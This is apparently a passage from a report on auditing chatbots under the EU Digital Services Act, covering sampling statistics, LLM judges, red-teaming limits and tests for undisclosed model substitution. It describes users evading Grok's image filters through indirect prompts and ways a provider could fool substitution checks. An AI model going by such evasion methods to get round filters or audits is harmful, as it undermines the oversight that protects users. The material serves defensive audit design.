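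Sampling ordinary use would miss people who have learned to get around a chatbot's filters. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that users could still get explicit images by describing what they wanted indirectly, although researchers say Grok's new filters appear to have reduced the digital undressing of real people. An audit of these filters therefore needs to include prompts that contain none of the obvious words.

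Hostile testing of an image generator is legally risky because a successful prompt may produce an illegal image. To test whether Grok undresses people in photographs, an auditor could use pictures of adult volunteers who have consented in writing. To test prompts for images of children, the company could run them through its filter in a test environment with the image generator disconnected. The auditor would learn which prompts the filter refuses without anyone creating an image, but couldn't test any later filter that checks finished images.

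## Working out how much a sample of answers proves

Suppose an auditor draws 300 questions at random from those that voters ask a chatbot, and every answer is acceptable. The audit criterion covers all such questions, not just these 300. The highest violation rate consistent with this result depends on the size of the sample, how the auditor drew it, how reliable the grading was, and whether the company treated the auditor's questions like everyone else's.

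### What a clean result proves

If a chatbot gets 1% of questions wrong, the chance that it answers 300 random questions without an error is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. If it gets 2% wrong, the chance is only 0.2%. An auditor who finds no errors in 300 answers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 1%. A rate of 0.5% is still quite possible, because a chatbot with that rate would make no errors in 300 answers 22% of the time. When a sample has no errors, the auditor can estimate the upper limit by dividing three by the number of questions, so lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions.

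Small violation rates matter because so many people use these services. If each of the 159.1 million monthly EU users counted for ChatGPT's designation asked one question a month, a 0.1% violation rate would mean about 159,000 violating answers a month.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares these requirements with eight existing test sets. Seven are large enough for a result with no failures to rule out a 1% failure rate, but none is large enough to rule out 0.1%. For example, a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set.

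Whether a sample with no failures is good enough depends on the failure rate that can be tolerated. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no failures in 20 cases, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the failure rate. That passed because the researchers had set a tolerance of 20% in advance. The same result would be almost no evidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

Requiring zero failures can also make a compliant system fail the test. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.5% complies with a 1% limit, but it would fail a 300-question test 78% of the time. With more questions, the auditor can allow some failures. In each row of this table, a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing.

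| Questions | Failures allowed | Chance that a chatbot with a 0.5% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 44% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 92% |

A chatbot that doesn't pass hasn't necessarily broken the limit. With 300 questions, it takes seven failures to show that the true error rate is above 1%, so one to six failures are inconclusive. An auditor who passed every chatbot with fewer than seven failures would pass one with a 2% error rate about 60% of the time. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead assume that the system exceeds the limit until the data show otherwise. This assumption suits a DSA audit better, because a positive conclusion requires a high level of assurance.

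### Why a new prompt is worth more than a repeat

An auditor who needs 1,000 answers could ask 1,000 questions once each or 100 questions ten times each. The second option is less work but much less informative, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. If the chatbot has the wrong deadline for Malta, asking ten times mostly confirms the same error.

Statisticians use a correlation, ρ, to measure how alike the answers to the same prompt tend to be. It is 0 if a prompt that has failed once is no more likely than any other to fail again, and 1 if every prompt either always fails or never does. If the auditor asks each prompt k times, the design effect is 1 + (k − 1)ρ. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would provide as much evidence. For 100 prompts asked ten times each with ρ = 0.6, the design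 effect is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, so the 1,000 answers provide about as much evidence as 156 independent ones.

| Prompts | Times each | Independent answers they are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 156 |
| 200 | 5 | 294 |
| 500 | 2 | 625 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

Even with endless repeats, the 100 prompts would never provide more evidence than 167 independent answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that repeats average out the randomness in each answer, but not the luck of which prompts the auditor drew. Miller also warns against getting steadier results by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. Doing so changes the behaviour under test and can even make the estimate less precise.

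The design effect is an approximation, and it is least reliable when a test finds no failures. If all 1,000 answers to the 100 prompts are acceptable, an auditor who treats them as independent would report an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. Counting only one answer per prompt gives a safe limit of 3%. The correct limit is somewhere in between, but the auditor can't estimate ρ from a test without failures and has to take it from an earlier one. Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size of 156 into the exact formula for independent answers, and recommends a model that represents the correlation directly. Corrections for correlation also need enough separate prompts. *GYROval* (2026) points out that standard methods tend to give intervals that are too narrow when there are fewer than about 50 groups of related answers.

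The auditor still needs repeats to learn about particular prompts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that 81.7% of prompt-model combinations showed no failure in three tries, and that a small number of prompts accounted for most of the failures. Three tries are too few to call a prompt safe, since a prompt that fails 10% of the time will show no failure in three tries 73% of the time. The auditor also needs some repeats to estimate ρ, and may have to rely on repeats when there are few distinct questions to ask, as with a rule that affects only one small group of voters.

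An audit report should state whether it counts prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's fact sheet for Claude 2, an older model, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt. The share of prompts with a harmful response was 1.2%, but the share of harmful responses could have been anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%, depending on how many of the five were harmful for each of those four prompts. Users receive responses, so the share of harmful responses matters more to them.

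### Deciding which answers are violations

All these calculations assume that someone has graded every answer correctly, which is fairly easy for a polling date but much harder for a legal question. For *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), three legal experts judged whether posts were prosecutable under Greek law. Their average agreement was 0.19, which the researchers describe as poor to slight. In *Towards Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (2023), ten law students scored much higher, at 0.623. They worked from written definitions and case law, and a law professor supervised the project. The two studies used different posts, laws and measures of agreement, so the guidance may not explain the whole gap. The results are still a good reason to give graders a detailed codebook and a trial round before the audit.

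When violations are rare, graders can have high raw agreement even if they often disagree about which answers are violations. Tonneau and colleagues' annotators agreed on more than 97% of tweets when looking for scams, but their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was only 0.25. Two graders who each flag 20 of 1,000 answers, with only five in common, would get similar figures.

Large audits need more grading than experts can do, so auditors increasingly use a language model as a judge. *Can't LLMs do that?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop on this idea, in which twelve participants from law, technology and the social sciences tried prompts for DSA audits. They thought language models could help annotate content on a larger scale, but stressed that people must oversee the process. The workshop's findings can help auditors design such a process but don't establish how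 accurately the models grade.

Human annotators make mistakes too. In *Automate or Assist?* (2024), lawyers reviewed passages from US death penalty trials on which a human annotator and a model had disagreed about gendered language, without knowing which judgement was the model's. Where only the model had flagged a passage, the lawyers agreed with it 72.7% of the time. But for one theme, hypersexualisation, they agreed with only 10% of its decisions. An auditor should therefore have experts review disagreements blind, and check the model judge separately for each kind of violation.

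### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Two figures describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it leaves alone. The share it flags overall is a mixture of correct and false flags:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend:

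true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 500 of 10,000 answers, or 5%. The estimated true violation rate is (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or 2.3%. That is about 230 violations, of which the judge would flag about 207. It would also flag about 293 of the 9,770 acceptable answers, so most of its flags would be wrong.

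The result depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity. If the sensitivity were 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise only to 2.6%. If the specificity were 96% instead of 97%, the estimate would fall to 1.2%, and at 95% it would be zero. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at the image-sharing platform Pinterest, which uses a language model to grade samples of content every day. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false. The paper's rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false-flag rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, and in the chatbot example it is three-fifths of the measured rate.

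The auditor has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have graded, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues combine the sources of error in one formula. In it, θ is the true violation rate, p the share of answers the judge flagged, n the number it judged, q₁ its sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. To check the judge, people graded m₁ violations and m₀ acceptable answers.

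variance of θ = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

If the auditor knew the judge's accuracy exactly, the 95% confidence interval in the example would be about 1.8–2.8%. If the accuracy is instead estimated from 100 violations and 500 acceptable answers, the interval widens to 0.3–3.9% with Lee and colleagues' adjustment for small samples. Over 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the judge's specificity, so checking 5,000 acceptable answers instead of 500 would narrow the interval to 1.6–3.1%.

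In this case the auditor would have done better without the judge. If experts had graded 600 random answers and found 14 violations, the interval would be about 1.3% to 3.9%. Lee and colleagues likewise found that none of the seven judges they tested on one benchmark did better than the same number of human grades used alone. A judge helps most when about half of the answers are bad, and legal violations are seldom that common.

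The auditor can still use the judge to sort the answers. Experts could grade all 500 flagged answers and a random 1,000 of the other 9,500. The first group would contain about 207 violations, and the second would show roughly how many the judge had missed. With these 1,500 human grades, the auditor would know the true violation rate to within about half a percentage point.

A weak judge can also make an audit almost impossible to pass. Feng and colleagues set a maximum flagged share for passing, which allows for uncertainty about the judge. With a 1% limit and the 600 human grades in the example, their formula gives a maximum of about 2.6%. The judge flags 3% of acceptable answers, so even a flawless chatbot would normally fail. An auditor should calculate whether a flawless chatbot is likely to pass before paying for 10,000 answers.

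The auditor also can't assume that an LLM judge is equally accurate on every set of answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured one judge's accuracy on biology answers by two different models. Sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for the other's. Using the same correction for the judge's errors on two models can make the worse model look better.

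The same problem is likely to arise when answers are in different languages. Suppose the judge flags 10% of answers in Maltese. Using the judge's accuracy figures for English, the auditor would estimate a violation rate of 8%. But if the judge's specificity in Maltese is 92%, the true rate is 2.4%. The auditor therefore needs human grades in every language, at least until those grades show that the judge is equally accurate in all of them.

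### Weighting the sample to match real use

An auditor who knows the mix of questions users ask can weight the answers to match it. If the audit set has 500 questions about registration and 500 about candidates, but users ask about registration nine times as often, each registration answer should count nine times as much as each candidate answer.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends mostly on half of the answers. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 610, so the weighted estimate is roughly as precise as one from 610 questions in the right proportions. The loss of precision may be worth accepting, since the auditor also gets a decent estimate for candidates.

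To find rare violations, Pinterest samples more of the content that its safety software rates as risky, then weights each item to cancel out its higher chance of selection. It also measures the share of views that go to violating content instead of the share of posts that violate its rules, because a post may have millions of viewers or none. An auditor of Grok's public images on X would face the same choice between counting images and counting views.

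Weighting the answers cannot make up for questions the auditor never asked. Kaur compared two well-known sets of hostile prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. An auditor who finds no failures on such a set cannot put a limit on the failure rate in ordinary use without showing that the two rates are related.

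### Testing 24 languages at once

The more languages an auditor tests, the more likely it is that at least one will show an apparent breach by chance. Suppose a chatbot is exactly at the limit in all 24 official EU languages, and the auditor reports a breach in any language where a compliant system would have at most a 5% chance of producing the result. The chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 71%.

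The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which would lower it to 0.21% for each language. Holm's method is slightly less strict because it relaxes the threshold as it moves from the strongest result to the weakest. *PresenceBench* (2026) used it on a comparison in which one version of a system had six safety failures in 72 cases and another had one. The chance of so large a gap without a real difference was 11.6% before the correction and 57.9% after. The researchers reported the gap as something to investigate, not as a finding.

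No correction is necessary for concluding that the chatbot complies in every language, provided it has to pass all 24 tests. A breach in Maltese would go undetected only if the Maltese test missed it, and the chance of that is still at most 5%. But a good chatbot is more likely to fail at least one of 24 tests than to fail a single test. With 3,000 questions per language, a chatbot with a true rate of 0.5% in every language would pass each test 92% of the time but all 24 only about 12% of the time. Raising its chance of passing all 24 to 95% would take roughly 6,000 questions per language, or 144,000 in total.

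Translating one set of questions into every language saves work, but the answers to different translations of the same question aren't independent. Miller examined a mathematics test whose 2,500 questions were 250 problems in several languages. Accounting for this repetition nearly doubled the margin of error of the overall score. The repetition matters less when each language is judged against its own limit, though a badly chosen question would then distort the results for all 24 languages.

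### When to stop, and what to fix in advance

An auditor who gets one failure in 299 questions, and then keeps asking more in the hope of a pass, makes a wrong pass more likely. A chatbot can pass a 1% limit with no failures in 299 questions, one in 473, two in 628 or three in 773. Trying each of these in turn gives the chatbot four chances, so one with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would pass about 11% of the time instead of 5%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that someone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test will eventually get a significant result even if there is nothing to find.

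The auditor can avoid this by fixing the number of questions in advance or by using a method designed for repeated checks. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains one such method as a bet against the claim under test, in a game that is fair if the claim is true. To test the claim that the violation rate is at least 1%, the auditor starts with one euro and bets against it. One possible bet multiplies the money by 1.00808 after each acceptable answer and by 0.2 after each violation. If the true rate is 1% or more, the auditor can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching 20 euros is at most 5%. So the auditor can check after every answer and pass the chatbot as soon as the total reaches 20 euros.

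If there are no violations, this takes 373 answers, compared with 299 for the fixed test, so being able to stop or continue at any point requires only 74 more. Each violation adds another 200.

An auditor can also stop testing once the estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that does this. In nine trials, it would have saved 57–97% of the planned tests, with scores that differed from the full results by 0.6 percentage points on average. Those trials aimed for an interval five percentage points wide, which is far too wide to test a 1% limit. When the measured rate falls below 1%, the software treats the interval as five times its actual width, so it stops later. A legal auditor would still need to set a much narrower target.

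The auditor should also decide in advance what counts as a violation. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compared several open models and found that GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of its answers, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.1%. The comparison therefore depends on whether gibberish counts as a failure, and someone who chose the definition after seeing the results could influence which model looked worse.

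Kaur recommends registering the types of harm, the target rates, the sampling method and the decision rule before the test. For a chatbot audit, the plan should also cover weights, languages, the judge and how to treat refusals. The auditor can still follow up surprises. If Maltese-language answers about postal voting look unusually bad, the auditor should draw a new sample of those questions and test them separately, because the first sample prompted the suspicion.

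### Why a random sample can't bound the worst case

Sampling works for ordinary use because the auditor's prompts are drawn from the same pool as users' prompts. An attacker instead looks for prompts that make the system fail. Suppose one in every million possible prompts reliably makes a chatbot write a fake polling notice. An auditor who tries 3,000 random prompts has a 0.3% chance of finding one. An attacker who finds one can publish it, and the chatbot will then fail every time someone uses it.

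In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict risks somewhat beyond the sample. They estimated each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer, even if it usually failed to, and used the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest in a much larger set of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were accurate to within a factor of ten. The method is useful for estimating how risk grows as more people use a system, but it assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. That assumption fails when an attacker learns from each refusal.

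Auditors can use skilled testers who adapt in the same way, but then they can't count each prompt as a separate test. Kaur explains that an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last answer, has carried out one trial. A second trial requires someone else to start from scratch. Auditors also can't use the results to estimate an average failure rate, because the testers deliberately look for weak points. Zhou and colleagues show that passing such a test certifies a system as robust only if the testers' strategy would eventually find any sizeable weakness, which is hard to establish for human attackers.

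An auditor can at least measure how good the testers are by giving them a model known to be unsafe. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break the audited model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the team instead breaks 85% of acceptable models, the same failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. An auditor who reports that five teams found nothing should therefore also report how many of the five broke the known unsafe model.

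## Checking that the tested model is the one users get

If the auditor tests one model and users get another, even a precisely measured violation rate may be wrong for the users. Model substitution means serving users a different model from the one the company named or the auditor tested. On 29 January 2026, for example, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to another with twice as many parameters, and recorded the switch in its public changelog. The substitute can also be a compressed copy of the original model. Compression (quantisation) stores each weight less precisely, for example in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory needed to store them.

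A company can also replace the model for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution and lists misconfiguration, cost control and misrepresentation as possible causes. Suppose the audited model breaks the criterion in 0.5% of its answers and a cheaper one in 5%. If the cheaper model answers 10% of users' questions, the overall violation rate is 0.95%, just within a 1% limit. If it answers 20%, the rate is 1.4%.

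A system's behaviour can change even when its model doesn't. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Grok ran on X with altered hidden instructions three times in 2025. Its developer blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure that made Claude's answers worse for weeks in 2025 and at their peak affected 16% of requests to one model. A company can also reduce how much a model reasons before it answers, which is the subject of *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026). And it can change the product after the audit, as Microsoft did when it cut Copilot's election blocking within three months.

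The best evidence of model substitution concerns resellers. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) tested ten commercial gateways, which resell access to many companies' models, and found model substitutions and inaccurate bills. A company that serves its own model is less able to deceive anyone about whose model it is, so an unannounced update or a routing fault is the more likely problem in a DSA audit.

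An auditor who questions the public product from ordinary accounts throughout the year measures the mix of models that users got. The risk that users got a different model from the one tested is a bigger threat to an audit that relied on an API, a named version or the company's test environment, or that tested in only one month.

### Telling substitution from honest variation

Honest companies can serve the same model in different ways. They choose the temperature, may exclude unlikely words or penalise repetition, and usually add hidden instructions. Differences in hardware can also change the answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) put 100 questions to several services with random word choice switched off, and compared the answers with those from their own copies of the same two models. The outputs never matched exactly, so an auditor who treated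 every difference as evidence of substitution would have accused all of these services.

Researchers disagree about when a variation in the model counts as a substitution. Cai and colleagues count an undisclosed 8-bit copy as a substitute. API-TAIL, a newer test, treats 8-bit copies as honest and examines only 4-bit ones separately. For a compliance audit, a difference matters only if it could change the result under the audit criterion. A company that tells the auditor it uses an 8-bit copy, and lets the auditor test that copy, has not made a substitution. The auditor should therefore list in advance which configurations count as the audited system.

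### The main families of tests

Cai and colleagues treat the problem as a statistical test. For any prompt, a model has a certain chance of giving each possible answer. The auditor starts by assuming that these chances are the same for the model the company names and the one it serves, then looks for evidence against that assumption. The test is judged by its false-alarm rate (how often it flags an honest company) and its power (how often it catches a dishonest one).

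The simplest test is to ask the chatbot what it is. Models can often name their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of direct questions about size or compression got a reliable answer. A hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" can also make the answer wrong.

Another approach is to train a classifier to recognise a model's style. In earlier research, classifiers told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger and smaller versions of the same model with about 80%. Cai and colleagues tested whether the approach could tell four models from their compressed copies, and accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, no better than chance.

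Benchmarks are also poor at detecting whether a provider has compressed a model. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a widely used knowledge test, and a copy compressed to 8-bit precision scored 77.8%. If a provider doesn't disclose its temperature, the setting that controls how random the outputs are, it can also attribute a lower score to that setting.

Model equality testing compares whole sets of answers. The auditor collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, and measures how much the two sets differ. The auditor then shuffles all the answers together, splits them at random into two new sets, and measures the difference again, repeating this many times. If the original difference is larger than 95% of the differences after shuffling, the test flags the service. The test can detect some complete replacements, but when only 20% of the answers came from a compressed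 copy, it detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, which is no better than its allowed false-alarm rate.

The strongest software test uses the probabilities that some APIs return with each word. Even compressing the model changes these probabilities, though they also vary a little with hardware and software. The auditor needs the true model for comparison, and a company can prevent the test by withholding the probabilities.

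### How API-TAIL works

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) needs only the text of the answers. It targets the hard case in which a provider sends a small share of requests to a cheaper model. It relies on the observation that a legitimate setting, such as a higher temperature, makes all the answers somewhat more unusual, while a substitute model makes a few of them very unusual.

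The auditor first collects, say, 200 answers to 200 different prompts and runs each one through a copy of the claimed model. At every step the model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The surprisal of the token that actually appeared is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a token with a 50% chance has a surprisal of 0.7 and one with a 1% chance has 4.6. The model's probabilities also show how much surprisal to expect at that step and how much it should vary. The score for a whole answer is:

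z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / √(sum of the variances)

Suppose an answer has a total surprisal of 115, and the expected total under the claimed model is 80 with a standard deviation of 10. The answer's score is 3.5, and the claimed model would rarely produce an answer that scores so high.

These scores depend on the temperature, which the auditor doesn't know. So the second step is to try every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keep the one at which the 200 scores add up to almost zero. This single adjustment removes most of the effect of legitimate settings, but it can't make the substitute's answers look normal without making the other answers look too predictable.

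Third, the auditor counts the answers that still score above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution exactly, only about one in four batches of 200 answers from the tested model would contain such an answer. In practice these answers are more common, because hidden instructions and repetition penalties don't affect scores in quite the same way as a change of temperature.

The last step is to set the threshold. The auditor generates answers with the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, including different temperatures, penalties, compression levels and a default hidden instruction. For each configuration, the auditor simulates many honest audits and finds the count that 95% of those audits don't exceed. The highest of these counts is the threshold, which was between five and eight answers out of 200 in the four experiments.

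If a provider replaces 10% of the answers, about 20 of the 200 come from the substitute. With a threshold of seven, the test detects the substitution only if at least eight of the 200 answers score above 3, so a substitute whose answers score that high only a quarter of the time will usually go undetected.

### What API-TAIL detects and misses

Mei and colleagues tested the method on two open models that many providers offer, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. They first ran it on 26 ordinary endpoints, which are services that answer requests for a model. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on these endpoints, all of which they had classed as honest. They then mixed real answers from substitutes into answers from the claimed model. With 200 requests and 10% of answers substituted, the power (the chance of detecting the substitution) was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 settings. It was at least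 89% in all six Gemma settings. The table gives the results for the ten Qwen settings, where short answers had up to 30 tokens and long ones up to 400.

| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | Power, short answers | Power, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Previous release, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model | 73% | 100% |
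| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller related model | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |

The zero matters because more data barely helps. With 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced, the test's power was still only 7%. The same previous release was much easier to detect when another provider served it, so the result depends on how the substitute runs as well as on which model it is. For a compliance audit, the hard-to-detect case is the most worrying, because a company that quietly kept an old version in service to save money would be using this kind of substitute.

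A flag doesn't prove substitution either. One provider discloses that it adds hidden instructions, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Consumer chatbots all have such instructions, so an auditor would need the company's wording to set a fair threshold. Conversely, the test nearly always passed endpoints serving 4-bit copies of the model when answers were short.

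A company, TokenRhythm Technologies, wrote the paper, and auditors should try the method on endpoints whose model they know before relying on the figures for a legal conclusion. The comparison with two earlier tests needs particular caution. Neither test had any power against 10% substitution, but Mei and colleagues had adapted both and set their thresholds to cover the same wide range of honest settings.

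Repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely. If an auditor tested an honest endpoint every week with a 6.9% false-alarm rate, and the results were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 98%. A single flag should therefore lead to a larger test with new prompts. This is practical because 200 requests cost less than 16 US cents and the scoring takes two to eight minutes on one graphics processor (GPU).

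### When the auditor doesn't have the weights

API-TAIL needs the claimed model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but an auditor of ChatGPT or Gemini needs the company's help. The auditor could collect answers from ordinary accounts and have the company score them on its own servers. To check that the company is using the right weights, the auditor could secretly add answers from the audited test environment, which should look typical, and answers from a different model, which shouldn't.

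Auditing a reseller is easier because the auditor can compare its responses with those from the model's official API. *KBF* (2026) does this with questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. The method detected all 155 substitutions in its tests and flagged none of the 16 controls with no substitution, though zero out of 16 is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 17%. This comparison isn't possible when the company under audit runs the official API, because the auditor has no independent reference.

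Zhang, Sun and colleagues proposed another method for hosted models, SUMMARK, in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (October 2026). Some chatbots show a short summary of their reasoning next to the answer. SUMMARK hides a statistical mark in that summary and does not change the answer.

Before deployment, the auditor uses a secret key to choose a different list of tokens for each model, each covering about 30% of the vocabulary. The auditor then trains a small add-on for each model so that the model uses its listed tokens more often in summaries. To check a published summary later, the auditor needs only the summary, the claimed model's name and the key. If the claimed model's summaries typically contain 100 listed tokens out of 200, and the published summary contains only 60, it probably did not come from that model.

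Zhang and colleagues tested this on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method detected at least 87% of substitutions in every pairing, and close to 100% in most. Shuffling sentences or deleting words made almost no difference. Translating the summary into a second language and back lowered the detection rate to 79% on average and 57% in the worst case. A substitute trained to imitate marked summaries evaded detection up to 63% of the time.

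The main weakness is that the mark certifies only the summary, so a company could write the answer with a cheap model and the summary with the right one. The company also has to install the auditor's add-on in its live product, which demands much more of it than handing over data. SUMMARK therefore suits a company that wants to show it is honest better than one that an auditor has reason to doubt.

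### Proofs that keep the model secret

Cryptography can replace statistical evidence with a proof about a particular answer. The company first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, which cryptographers call a commitment. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the weights, but it prevents the company from later presenting different weights as the same model. The fingerprint alone doesn't show which model answered a given question.

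A zero-knowledge proof supplies that link by showing that an answer came from the committed model and a given input, without revealing the weights. In the usual method, which Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, the company turns the model's calculation into equations between whole numbers, commits to all the intermediate values, and answers random challenges about them. One common technique checks a sum of a million terms in 20 short rounds, and a company that cheated would almost certainly fail one of them. The company replaces functions that are awkward to write as equations with lookups in a fixed table.

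*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses a separate proof for each layer, or successive stage, of a model's calculation. Each proof includes fingerprints of the layer's input and output. The auditor checks that every proof matches the published fingerprint of the weights and that each layer's output is the next layer's input.

Checking a proof is usually fast, but making one takes a lot of computation. The table compares four systems, though the researchers used different hardware and input lengths, so the times are only a rough guide. The figures for FlashProve, which Anthropic developed, come from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*.

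| System | Model | Time to make the proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoZK | GPT-2 Small (0.12 billion parameters) | About 14 minutes, projected | Yes |
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (401 billion parameters, 16 billion used per token) | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

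These are advances, but each has limits. Sable's proofs leak a little information, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. Sable also proves the output of a whole-number version of the model, so its proofs apply to what users get only if they get that version too. That version's most likely next token matches the original's only 86% of the time. By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token of the reply. It doesn't check the random choice of words or detect whether the company cut the reply short.

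*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to cover what commercial services add, including hidden instructions and hidden reasoning, without changing how the company runs its model. The full proof took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and part of the argument that the proof keeps everything secret is unfinished.

Faster protocols check only part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one that commits to all the intermediate values of a 7-billion-parameter model in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals those along a path through the network. A zkLLM proof for the same model took 388 seconds. The drawback of the faster protocol is that its proof reveals some of the model's weights.

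An auditor only needs proofs of a random sample of answers, if the company has to commit to every answer as it gives it and the auditor picks the sample later. If 10% of the answers came from another model, a sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one that the company can't prove. At Sable's price of 6.4 US cents for a 4,096-token request, those proofs cost less than two dollars. Detecting 1% substitution with the same probability takes 299 requests and about 19 dollars. The company mustn't know in advance which answers the auditor will pick, and the auditor has to treat a missing proof as a failure.

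Even a perfect proof covers only the calculation that the equations describe. A web search could still change the input beforehand, or a filter could replace the answer afterwards. The proof also doesn't show that the fingerprint belongs to the model being audited. To check that, the auditor has to compute the fingerprint from the model under test or demand proofs for some of the answers given during the audit.

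### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the computer's operator can't alter unnoticed. The chip computes fingerprints of the software and weights loaded there and signs them with a key from the manufacturer. An auditor who knows the audited system's fingerprints can use this signed statement, called an attestation, to check whether the machine is running that system.

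The protection adds much less overhead than cryptographic proofs do. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on an Nvidia H100 with and without it. With 64 requests at once, throughput fell by 2.9%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, and the first token took 79 milliseconds instead of 68. With a single request, throughput fell by 15%. The tests used one chip and a small model, so the overhead may differ for a large model spread over many chips.

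The auditor has to trust the manufacturer instead of the company, and a flaw in the chip or the protected software could invalidate the attestation. The fingerprint only identifies the attested software, so someone also has to check what that software does, including whether it forwards some questions to a different model. Cai and colleagues therefore call for open-source components and a way to verify the fingerprints of models.

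A chatbot's hidden instructions, filters and search tool may run on ordinary servers outside the protected area, and so may the router that sends each question to a machine. The router could then send the auditor's questions to an attested machine and everyone else's to ordinary ones. To prevent this, the protected area has to sign every answer, and users or the auditor have to check a sample of the signatures.

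For most DSA audits, attestation looks more practical than zero-knowledge proofs because it can cover filters and instructions if the company moves them into the protected area. But the company has to build attestation into its system. An auditor who gets neither attestation nor proofs can still monitor the system from outside for changes.

### Monitoring for changes after the audit

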